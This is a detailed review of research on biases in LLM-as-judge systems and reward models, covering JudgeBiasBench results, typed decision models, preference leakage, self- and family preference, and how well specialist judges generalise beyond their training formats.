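Zhou and colleagues tested seven prompted judges, four generative specialists and seven reward models. The four specialists were JudgeLM, Auto-J, the 7B version of Prometheus 2, and Selene-1-Mini, which the company Atla built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and released in 2025.

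Reward models score one answer at a time and do not use the surrounding text, so only the nine biases that involve changing an answer apply to them. Their overall scores are averages over those nine, while the other judges' are averages over twelve. The table therefore gives one average BSR for the nine shared biases and another for the bandwagon, reflection and position tests, both weighted by the number of pairs. All figures are percentages.

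| Judge | Kind | Clean accuracy | BSR, all that apply | BSR, nine biases | BSR, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 83.9 | 10.2 | 8.5 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 83.4 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 11.5 |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 83.8 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Prompted | 80.4 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 75.8 | 22.2 | 20.8 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompted | 71.8 | 26.9 | 24.6 | 31.6 |
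| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompted | 69.1 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 36.6 |
| Selene-1-Mini | Specialist | 75.2 | 23.9 | 27.6 | 16.4 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Specialist | 53.4 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 27.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | Specialist | 65.6 | 38.5 | 46.7 | 22.1 |
| Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | Specialist | 66.1 | 42.4 | 51.8 | 23.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 83.0 | 11.4 | 11.4 | n/a |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 80.3 | 11.4 | 11.4 | n/a |
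| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 79.8 | 20.6 | 20.6 | n/a |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 79.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | Reward model | 83.1 | 23.3 | 23.3 | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM | Reward model | 80.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM | Reward model | 79.3 | 26.6 | 26.6 | n/a |

The judges differ most in how they handle concrete but misleading detail, which overturned 75.1% of Auto-J's correct verdicts and 68.6% of Prometheus's, but only 15.9% for the prompted Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7% for Claude. A confident tone overturned 68.4% of Prometheus's correct verdicts, and added citations overturned 62.5%. Guessing alone would overturn about 50%, so it can't explain rates this high. Auto-J was also very sensitive to length, at 73.8%, though GPT-3.5 was close at 66.0%.

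The specialists compared better with the general models on tests that left the text of the answers unchanged. On the bandwagon, reflection and position tests, all four specialists had a lower BSR than the prompted Qwen2.5-7B, and three also had a lower one than the newer Qwen3-8B. Much of this advantage came from the position test. Swapping the answers overturned 15.5% of Auto-J's correct verdicts but 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's. Auto-J's developers trained it on every pair in both orders, but took no comparable measure against bias from concrete detail or a confident tone.

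Attractive formatting biases nearly every judge. It was the worst category for both Claude, at 22.1%, and the GRM reward model, at 50.2%. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the same bias in five general models from 2024 and 2025 by showing them identical content in Markdown (with headings, lists and bold type) and in plain prose. Four strongly preferred Markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the 57% average of two human annotators. General models are thus more robust than the early specialists in most respects, but far from unbiased.

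### Are general models more robust because they are general?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose judges are more robust, and suggest that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial features. Most of the results in the table fit the first claim, but they can't establish the second because the two groups of judges differ in too many ways besides fine-tuning.

Size is the clearest of these. The four prompted judges at the top are large models, while the specialists have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters the same generative judge training, the larger models had noticeably lower BSRs. The gap between specialist and prompted judges is much smaller when the models are similar in size. Selene-1-Mini scored 23.9% and Qwen3-8B 22.2%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

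The age of the models also matters. JudgeLM and Auto-J date from 2023, and GPT-3.5, the only prompted judge from that period, has a BSR of 35.2%, higher than JudgeLM's and only slightly lower than Auto-J's. But Auto-J and Prometheus were clearly more sensitive than GPT-3.5 to the nine biases that change an answer, so age does not explain the whole difference.

JudgeLM's BSR should be interpreted with particular caution because its clean accuracy of 53.4% is close to guessing. Many of the correct verdicts the score is based on were probably lucky guesses.

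The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models are the best evidence that specialist training does not generally make judges more biased. They have only 8 billion parameters each and only score answers, yet their BSR of 11.4% is slightly lower than DeepSeek-R1's on the same nine biases and clearly lower than o4-mini's. For the version built on Llama, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right. It was the only one of the 18 judges whose difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.056). Zhou and colleagues credit the larger and better-filtered preference data used to train the two models.

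Even so, the better answer's average lead over the worse one shrank after the rewriting in all seven reward models. It fell from 9.15 to 8.54 points for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and from 3.77 to 2.06 for GRM. A change in scores that leaves the verdict the same can still matter when developers use the score as a training reward.

### Specialists compared with their own base models

JudgeBiasBench also has results for several judges that share a starting model. Most of these results come from experiments in which Zhou and colleagues tested a new training method against ordinary training. "Ordinary preferences" here means pairs labeled for quality, with no examples designed to counter a bias.

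| Starting model | Judge | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with features added | BSR | Biases covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted, no judge training | 71.2 | 56.9 | 31.6 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Selene-1-Mini | 75.2 | 60.8 | 23.9 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model, ordinary preferences | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted, no judge training | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 12 |
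| Qwen2.5-7B | Generative judge, ordinary preferences | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward model, ordinary preferences | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 9 |

The misleading features lowered Selene's accuracy by 14.4 points and that of its base model, the prompted Llama, by 14.3, even though Selene's BSR is almost eight points lower. The BSR counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. Selene made 816 of those changes and 168 from wrong to right, a net loss of 648 correct verdicts. The prompted Llama's scores imply about 1,010 and 370, a net loss of about 640. Selene's training made it more accurate and less likely to change its verdicts, but the net loss stayed about the same.

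Ordinary training made the reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B more biased than the prompted base model. On the same nine biases, the reward model has a BSR of 33.3% and the prompted base 24.6%, a wider gap than the overall scores suggest. The reward model was also better at judging the original pairs. It seems to have learned something useful about quality, but also to favor features that often accompany quality more strongly than the base does.

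In contrast, the BSR of the generative judge made from the same base fell from 26.9% to 20.7%, and its loss of accuracy shrank from 10.4 to 8.2 points. Zhou and colleagues drew the training preferences for both judges from the same collection, but they first trained the generative judge to write out its reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. The two judges differ in both output format and training method, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

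The Llama reward model is harder to compare with its base because its 31.2% covers nine biases, while the prompted model's 31.6% covers twelve. Zhou and colleagues don't report separate scores for the prompted Llama, so its figure can't be recalculated for the same nine. Comparing reward models with one another is more informative. Among those that started from some version of Llama 3.1 8B, BSR ranges from 11.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2 to 31.2% for the model trained on ordinary preferences. Different specialist training therefore led to an almost threefold difference in BSR between models with nearly the same starting point.

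### Typed decision models in 2026

None of the judges in JudgeBiasBench is a 2026 model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer judges in October 2026, comparing eight *typed decision models* with seven prompted judges. A typed decision model reads a text and a question with fixed options, then returns a probability for each option without generating text. Most are ordinary language models fine-tuned to do this. Perplexity Decider, for example, is the open model Qwen3.8-27B with its text output replaced by a part that scores options.

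These models closely resemble specialist judges, but they are meant for many kinds of decisions, and their training data are not public. They also resemble reward models, but they can read both answers at once, so they can have a position bias. Their main attraction is their low price. A thousand judgments cost $0.02 with Perplexity Decider and $1.50 with Qwen3.8-27B as a prompted judge. The difference is mostly because the prompted judge also writes an explanation.

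Lukassen and colleagues adapted CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases, and used twelve tests. They sent every original prompt twice to find out how often a judge changes its verdict for no reason. If RR is the share of verdicts that stay the same after a misleading cue, and CR the share that stay the same when the prompt is simply repeated, the effect of the cue is the *excess*

$$E = (1 - \text{RR}) - (1 - \text{CR}) = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

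A judge that changes 26 of 100 verdicts after a cue and 10 of 100 on repetition alone has an excess of 16. Unlike the BSR, the excess corrects for the judge's unsteadiness. In one test the cue is a real flaw in the reasoning, so the excess counts verdicts that wrongly stayed the same. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased in a test only if the excess is reliably above 5 in 100.

Each typed decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests, and each of the five prompted judges from 2026 in three to five. The average excess differed less, at 11.5 for the median typed decision model and 9.7 for the median 2026 prompted judge. GPT-3.5's was 14.0 and GPT-4o's was 8.7. The two groups differed mainly in which cues biased them. All eight typed decision models had a position bias and five followed a claimed majority, but none of the 2026 prompted judges did either by this standard.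 Position bias was also negligible in all five general models in Soumik's study. However, all five 2026 prompted judges marked down a better answer for being padded, which only three of the typed decision models did.

Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Cloudflare's Clef, use the same base model as one of the prompted judges. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts for all three.

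| Cue | Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | Perplexity Decider | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 6 | 26 | 27 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 29 | 38 | 34 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Swapped order | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 35 | 29 | 29 |
| Padding in the better answer | 10 | 2 | 6 |
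| Average over all twelve tests | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

The claimed majority stands out because a single sentence, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question", changed more than four times as many verdicts in the fine-tuned models as in their base model. One possible reason is that a prompted judge can address the claim in its explanation, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it wrote that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy". A typed decision model has no such step. Lukassen and colleagues can't separate the effect of this difference from the effects of the fine-tuning, the form of the request or the way a model's output becomes a verdict.

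The gap in excess changes is less informative for swapped order. Clef changed 13.9% of its verdicts after a swap and Qwen3.8-27B changed 14.8%. Clef's excess over its rate of change on identical input is higher only because Qwen changed about 9% of its verdicts on identical input, while Clef changed none. As with Selene, fine-tuning produced a much steadier judge whose remaining changes are more systematic.

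The results for emotional tone are hard to interpret. After GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, median accuracy fell from 99% to 42% for the typed decision models and from 97% to 30% for the 2026 prompted judges. But both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an angry or fearful rewrite may reduce. Across all the tests, largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of both kinds of judge, with a correlation of 0.95. Some of what looks like bias may therefore come from flawed rewrites, which Lukassen and colleagues did not have people check.

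### Cues that judges punish

Lukassen and colleagues added some cues to each answer in turn, which exposed a weakness in tests that add them only to the worse answer. An invented citation in the worse answer raised the 2026 prompted judges' median accuracy from 67% to 89%, but the same kind of citation in the better answer lowered it to 31%, because the judges marked down whichever answer contained it. Some of the citations were implausible, so distrusting them may be sensible, but the verdicts still depended heavily on something other than the quality of the answers.

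JudgeBiasBench tests for authority bias by adding citations only to the worse answer and removing them from the better one. A judge that distrusts citations would therefore get a very low BSR, as would a judge that ignores them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.1%, against Prometheus's 62.5%, shows that citations rarely make Claude choose the wrong answer, but not that Claude is indifferent to them. Some of the general models' lead on authority bias may come from a bias against citations.

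The gender and race scores have a related problem, because JudgeBiasBench has no neutral control. Lukassen and colleagues included one, a note that the assistant was a software engineer, and it changed about as many verdicts as notes about gender, race or religion. A reward model that marks down an answer beginning with "I am a woman" may therefore be reacting to the off-topic opening. This can't fully explain the Tulu reward model's scores, because its BSR was 33.5% for gender and 55.0% for race even though both tests add the same kind of opening.

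## Where do a specialist judge's biases come from?

Reward models that started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B differed almost threefold in BSR, so the base model can't explain every bias. A specialist judge also learns from its teacher's verdicts and from the answers in its training pairs. The base model's developers first trained it on a vast amount of general text (*pretraining*) and usually then on example conversations and preferences (*post-training*). To show that a bias comes from one of these sources, researchers have to change only that source. They have done this for the base models of reward models and for the models that write training answers, but the evidence on generative specialist judges is mostly indirect.

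### The base model

Huang and colleagues suggest that judges may prefer long, fluent answers because they were first trained to write such answers. Their evidence is that a small DeBERTa classifier beat four specialist judges on LLMBar's adversarial sets. DeBERTa is an encoder, which learns to represent text but not to write it.

The comparison is too small to settle the matter. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) used the same four sets, which contain only 319 pairs in total. When the percentages are converted to pairs, DeBERTa led the best specialist 16 to 15 on the Manual set, 26 to 22 on GPTOut and 36 to 31 on Neighbor. The lead was large only on GPTInst, at 39 to 24 out of 92.

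DeBERTa also differs from the specialists in size, architecture and form of output, and any of these could explain its lead. Huang and colleagues had trained a version of Vicuna that outputs a choice instead of text, but they did not include it in the LLMBar comparison, where it would have helped to separate these explanations. DeBERTa still picked the wrong answer for 73% of the Neighbor pairs, so learning to write can't be the only reason judges pick these answers.

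Another of their experiments suggests that the judge data matter more than the base model. They trained three judges on the same data: a Vicuna that writes its verdict, a Vicuna that only outputs a choice or score, and DeBERTa. On the Prometheus test set, the three judges' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but only at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. DeBERTa scored answers much as the Vicunas did, even though it is 20 times smaller and had never learned to write. However, the test questions resembled the training data, and a base model's preferences might matter more on unfamiliar questions.

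General models have at least one bias before any judge training. Park and colleagues built 80 test pairs in which the worse answer is misleadingly attractive. On the 17 pairs that test length, Llama 2 Chat 70B chose the longer, worse answer every time, whichever answer came first. Auto-J, which was fine-tuned from the 13B version of the same model, was right 11.8% of the time. These scores exaggerate how common the bias is, because Park and colleagues looked for pairs that mislead judges. The scores also can't show whether Auto-J kept its base model's length bias or learned it again from its training data.

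The best evidence for inheritance from the base model comes from reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was also tested as a judge on JudgeBiasBench. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing. The answers came from dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One dictionary sorts words into *agency* (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and *communion* (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

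When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. The order reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Among the ten highest-scoring words in their shared vocabulary, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

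By itself, this comparison is only a correlation, because the ten models also differ in their training data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models underneath. They measured the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to each word as an answer, and found the same split in both the post-trained and the purely pretrained versions. They then compared the models across their whole shared vocabulary. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, its score is

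$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

A positive score means Llama is more likely to give that answer. The factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$ keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Finally, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings. On a set of 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. In runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce the gap. A reward model built on Qwen favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama one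 with the largest amount of data. Two published reward models from another team, trained on more than 630,000 preferences, also still differed strikingly. But that team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may preserve its preferences too.

This experiment shows inheritance, because only the base model changed. But the reward models inherited a preference between values, on questions with no right answer. Biases about length or tone may be less persistent. Christian and colleagues think that later training deals effectively with style and tone, possibly because preference data contain far more examples of good and bad style than comparisons of love with freedom. Still, if generative judges behave similarly, Auto-J's 3,436 training pairs would probably leave many of the base model's preferences in place.

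### The teacher and the writers of the answers

Park and colleagues attribute these biases to the answers in the training data. They argue that GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers and that it tends to write at length. A judge trained on such pairs can often reach the right verdict by choosing the answer that is longer or sounds more like GPT-4, without checking whether it is correct. In most of the existing judges' training sets they compared, the preferred answer was more often the longer one. Their own dataset, OffsetBias, consists of counterexamples that deliberately reverse this pattern.

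The length statistics show that judges could have learned the bias this way, but not that they did. The explanation fits Prometheus poorly because its developers tried to keep answer lengths uniform across the five scores. Prometheus 2 reused those answers, yet its two versions got only 17.6% and 14.7% of the length tests right. Mixtral, the base model of the larger version, got 35.3%. Some other part of the training, or the base model itself, must have contributed.

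Ordinary preference data can reduce length bias. Training on existing preference data raised Llama 3 8B's score on the length tests from 23.5% to 76.5% before Park and colleagues added any counterexamples. A dataset's effect therefore depends on more than whether it contains long preferred answers. Park and colleagues assume that judges' biases originate in pretraining and instruction-tuning, but they don't test this.

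A teacher can also pass on reasons for preferring an answer. One of Park and colleagues' test questions is whether exercise is good for mental health. The better answer says that regular exercise can help, while the worse one cites a 2019 study and claims that vigorous exercise can "even cure it". Auto-J chose the worse answer, and its reasons included that answer's specificity, citation and professional language. Auto-J was trained to imitate GPT-4's critiques, so it may have learned to look for these qualities without learning when to distrust them. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company as GPT-4, chose the better answer. This is one example, but it fits Auto-J's extreme sensitivity to concrete detail on JudgeBiasBench.

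Experiments on how a model's manner passes through training data come from research on a problem called *preference leakage*. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage* (not the team that made Auto-J), studied what happens when the model that writes training answers is related to the model that later acts as judge. They define three kinds of relationship:

- The writer and the judge are the same model.
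- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on the other's outputs.
- Both belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

By this definition, JudgeLM inherits from GPT-4.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model on each set of answers, which gave them three "students" that differed only in who had written their training data. The three original models then judged the students' answers in pairs. Let $\text{WR}(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score is

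$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

where $\text{AVG}(i,j)$ is the average of $\text{WR}(i,i)$ and $\text{WR}(i,j)$. The score measures how far each judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' ratings. If two students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%.

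With Mistral 7B as the student model, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair had exactly this score, averaged over two benchmarks. With the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the pair's score was 27.9%. Llama and Gemini, when paired, also favored their own students, scoring 16.4% with Mistral and 21.9% with Qwen. The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost no such effect, at -0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen. The next table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini changed with the relationship between writer and judge.

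| Relationship between writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts for the new student | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts for the new student | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
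| Same family, more distant version | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for a second Mistral model. The judge favored the second model almost as strongly as a model trained directly on the judge's answers.

The effect also depended on how the student learned. When students first trained on human-written answers and then used DPO to learn GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between pairs of answers, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Copying a model's text seems to pass on its style more strongly than learning which answers it prefers. Training a specialist judge on a teacher's written explanations might therefore pass on more than training it on the teacher's verdicts alone, but these students were learning to answer questions, not to judge.

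When asked which answers came from their own student, the judges generally did no better than guessing, so recognition does not seem to explain why they favored their students. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the training data had left detectable traces in their answers. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove particular features while keeping the content. Removing stylistic habits reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. This run used Gemini 2.0 because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

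The preference leakage score compares two judges on the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality can't produce it. But the score doesn't show which judge is wrong. To find out, Li and colleagues used human-labeled pairs in which one answer came from a model they consider a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when the human label favored the other answer than when it favored the student's.

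These experiments used only prompted judges, not fine-tuned ones, so they don't show that specialist judges take on their teachers' biases. A direct test would train two judges from the same base model on the same pairs, with verdicts from different teachers, and check whether each judge acquired its own teacher's biases. JudgeLM's position bias runs the opposite way from GPT-4's, which suggests that a judge would not copy its teacher's biases exactly.

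### Self-preference and family preference

Post-training gives a model its own style, and related models often have similar styles. If a judge prefers text in a style like its own, it will favor some of the models it is supposed to rank.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates a judge's favoritism toward its own answers from real differences in quality by comparing its verdicts with those of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The paper's DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the three models together pick it. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, it chose its own 52.3% of the time. The three models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by this measure Qwen did not favor itself. However, the three models' verdicts are an imperfect reference,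 because they agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs.

Self-preference appears before post-training. In one comparison, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points on DBG, a measure of self-preference, while the post-trained version scored 0.2. Small models also scored much higher than larger ones. Against answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 points and the 14B version scored 2.1.

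But some of this apparent self-preference may come from guessing. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers are actually better in only 8% of comparisons, its DBG score is 42 points even though it doesn't favor itself. A 0.5B model judging its own answers against a 70B model's is in roughly this position, so much of its score probably comes from judgment error.

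*Family preference* is the tendency to favor answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured it with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge graded its own answers.

An obvious measure is how much more often a judge chooses its own family than the other families. Awuni and colleagues show that this mostly measures how good the family's answers are. It made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi, the weakest, look neutral (-0.4). They therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. If $P(j,f)$ is the average share of wins that judges from family $j$ give to answers from family $f$, the preference of family $f$ for itself is

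$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the wins, while the other three judges gave them 42.1% on average, a family preference of 7.6 points. The preference was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Differences in quality did not seem to explain these results, since taking human verdicts into account on a subset of pairs labeled by people left the estimated preference almost unchanged.

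A possible explanation is that judges favor text they can easily predict. On average, a judge assigned tokens in answers from its own family about twice the probability it assigned to tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. This fits Huang and colleagues' idea that learning to write shapes how a model judges, but is only a correlation. Awuni and colleagues did not change how predictable the answers were, so some other feature that related models share could produce the same pattern.

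Chen and colleagues tested the effect of changing the post-training data. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations and had each model judge its own answers against the other's. Their self-preference (DBG) scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had post-trained on different data. (The paper also gives 10.5 and 2.1 for those versions, probably because of a labeling mistake, but the scores after shared training are lower either way.) The experiment shows that the choice of post-training data can change self-preference, but not that the two models became fairer judges, since training on the same conversations probably also made their answers more alike and left each with less of its own style to prefer.

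This training was for conversation rather than judging, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Awuni and colleagues tested a specialist judge. It is therefore unclear whether a judge like Selene-1-Mini, which is built on Llama 3.1, still favors Llama's answers after specialist training.

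## Do specialist judges learn to judge, or only to repeat their training format?

Huang and colleagues argue that the early specialist judges, trained on one kind of example, became good at one kind of judging and poor at every other. In the final version of their paper, from 2025, they claim that fine-tuning on a single task with a fixed template turns a language model into a *task-specific classifier*, which sorts familiar inputs into a few categories but no longer responds to instructions about how to judge. Later experiments by Singh and colleagues support a weaker claim. Their judges applied most of what they had learned to new answers and new questions, but did better on familiar ones.

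A judge that is fair in the template it was trained on may not be fair in another. For example, the small JudgeLM became more biased toward the first answer when it received reference answers in testing but not in training.

### Running the judges on one another's tests

PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus each came with a test set that resembled its training data. Huang and colleagues ran every judge on all four, changing the templates as little as possible. The first three tests are pairwise, and the figures are the percentage of verdicts that match the labels. The Prometheus test is pointwise, and its figures are correlations with the labels.

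| Judge | Training format | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Pairwise | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | Pairwise | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | Both | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | Pointwise | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer separately | Pointwise | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | n/a |
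| GPT-3.5 | None | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 79.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4 | None | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Prometheus easily beat GPT-4 on its own test but failed on all the others. It scored 29.0% on the PandaLM test, far below the 47.25% that a judge would get by always answering "response 2", which suggests that it often gave no proper verdict. When Huang and colleagues had it score the two answers separately, as it had learned to do, and then compared the scores, its result on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%, and it overtook JudgeLM and GPT-3.5 on Auto-J's test. So Prometheus could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, but not when it had to compare them in a pairwise template.

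The two judges trained only on pairwise comparisons had the opposite problem. Their scores for single answers correlated with the labels at only about 0.4. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, reached 0.614, almost as high as GPT-3.5, although it is also larger than the other two.

Huang and colleagues write that all four judges do best on their own training format, and the table supports that. But a judge can also do well on another judge's dataset. On PandaLM's test, Auto-J beat PandaLM, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and all three scored higher than GPT-3.5. People had labeled that test, so Auto-J and JudgeLM must have learned something about comparing answers that holds beyond their own data.

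Prometheus's lead over GPT-4 is weak evidence of its skill as a judge. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the Prometheus data to fit scores chosen in advance, so a high correlation partly measures how well a judge predicts the score each answer was written to fit. Prometheus could learn to do this from 100,000 examples, while GPT-4 had no such training.

All four judges were trained on single questions and answers. On MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, they got between 48.7% and 55.2% of verdicts right, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. The gap may not be specific to conversations for PandaLM and JudgeLM, because they were also more than 10 points behind GPT-4 on Auto-J's single-turn test. Auto-J's results are stronger evidence of a problem with conversations, because it trailed GPT-4 by 3 points on its own test and by 15 on MT-Bench.

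### Do specialist judges still follow instructions?

A user may want a judge to assess only one aspect of an answer, such as whether it is true or whether it is safe. Huang and colleagues adapted the judges' templates to ask about one such aspect and compared the results with those from the original, general templates. HaluEval tests for false statements, ToxicChat for toxic language and SALAD-Bench for safety. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

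| Test | Auto-J, general template | Auto-J, aspect template | Prometheus-7B, general template | Prometheus-7B, aspect template | GPT-4, aspect template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 59.6 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 47.9 | 72.5 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.5 | 53.1 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 72.0 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 64.5 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat | 87.7 | 87.4 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 94.5 |
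| SALAD-Bench | 71.8 | 86.9 | n/a | n/a | 98.8 |

Telling Prometheus what to look for made it slightly worse on every test, which is surprising because its training data had a separate rubric for each criterion. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges have lost the general ability to understand instructions. But they do not discuss the last row, SALAD-Bench, where the safety template raised Auto-J's accuracy by 15 points. Auto-J evidently responded to the new instruction on that test, which is also the only pairwise one of the five.

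The experiment also has no control. GPT-4 judged only with the aspect templates, so we can't tell how much a capable model gains from them. Small general models may not gain much either. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave a range of judges four prompts of increasing length and detail in *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (not Soumik's paper of the same main title). Only the best judges seemed to benefit from the extra detail, and the others agreed less with people as the instructions grew longer. The small size of the 7B and 13B specialists could therefore explain why the templates make little difference to them.

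The best evidence that specialist judges lose the ability to follow instructions comes from Huang and colleagues, who asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Both produced their usual output without any reasoning, and their accuracy fell by less than a point. The same request raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.7 points on JudgeLM's test and 5.6 on PandaLM's, and GPT-4's by 1.3 on PandaLM's.

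PandaLM may not have lost the ability to follow instructions, because its base model, LLaMA 7B, was only pretrained and had never learned to follow them. A loss is more plausible for JudgeLM, whose base model, Vicuna, is a chat model.

Adding a few example judgments to the prompt separates specialists from general models less clearly. JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test fell from 68.2% to 41.1%, but PandaLM's own accuracy did not change and Auto-J's fell by 3.8 points. Huang and colleagues write that the proprietary models improved by a large margin with both techniques, but in their own results the examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%.

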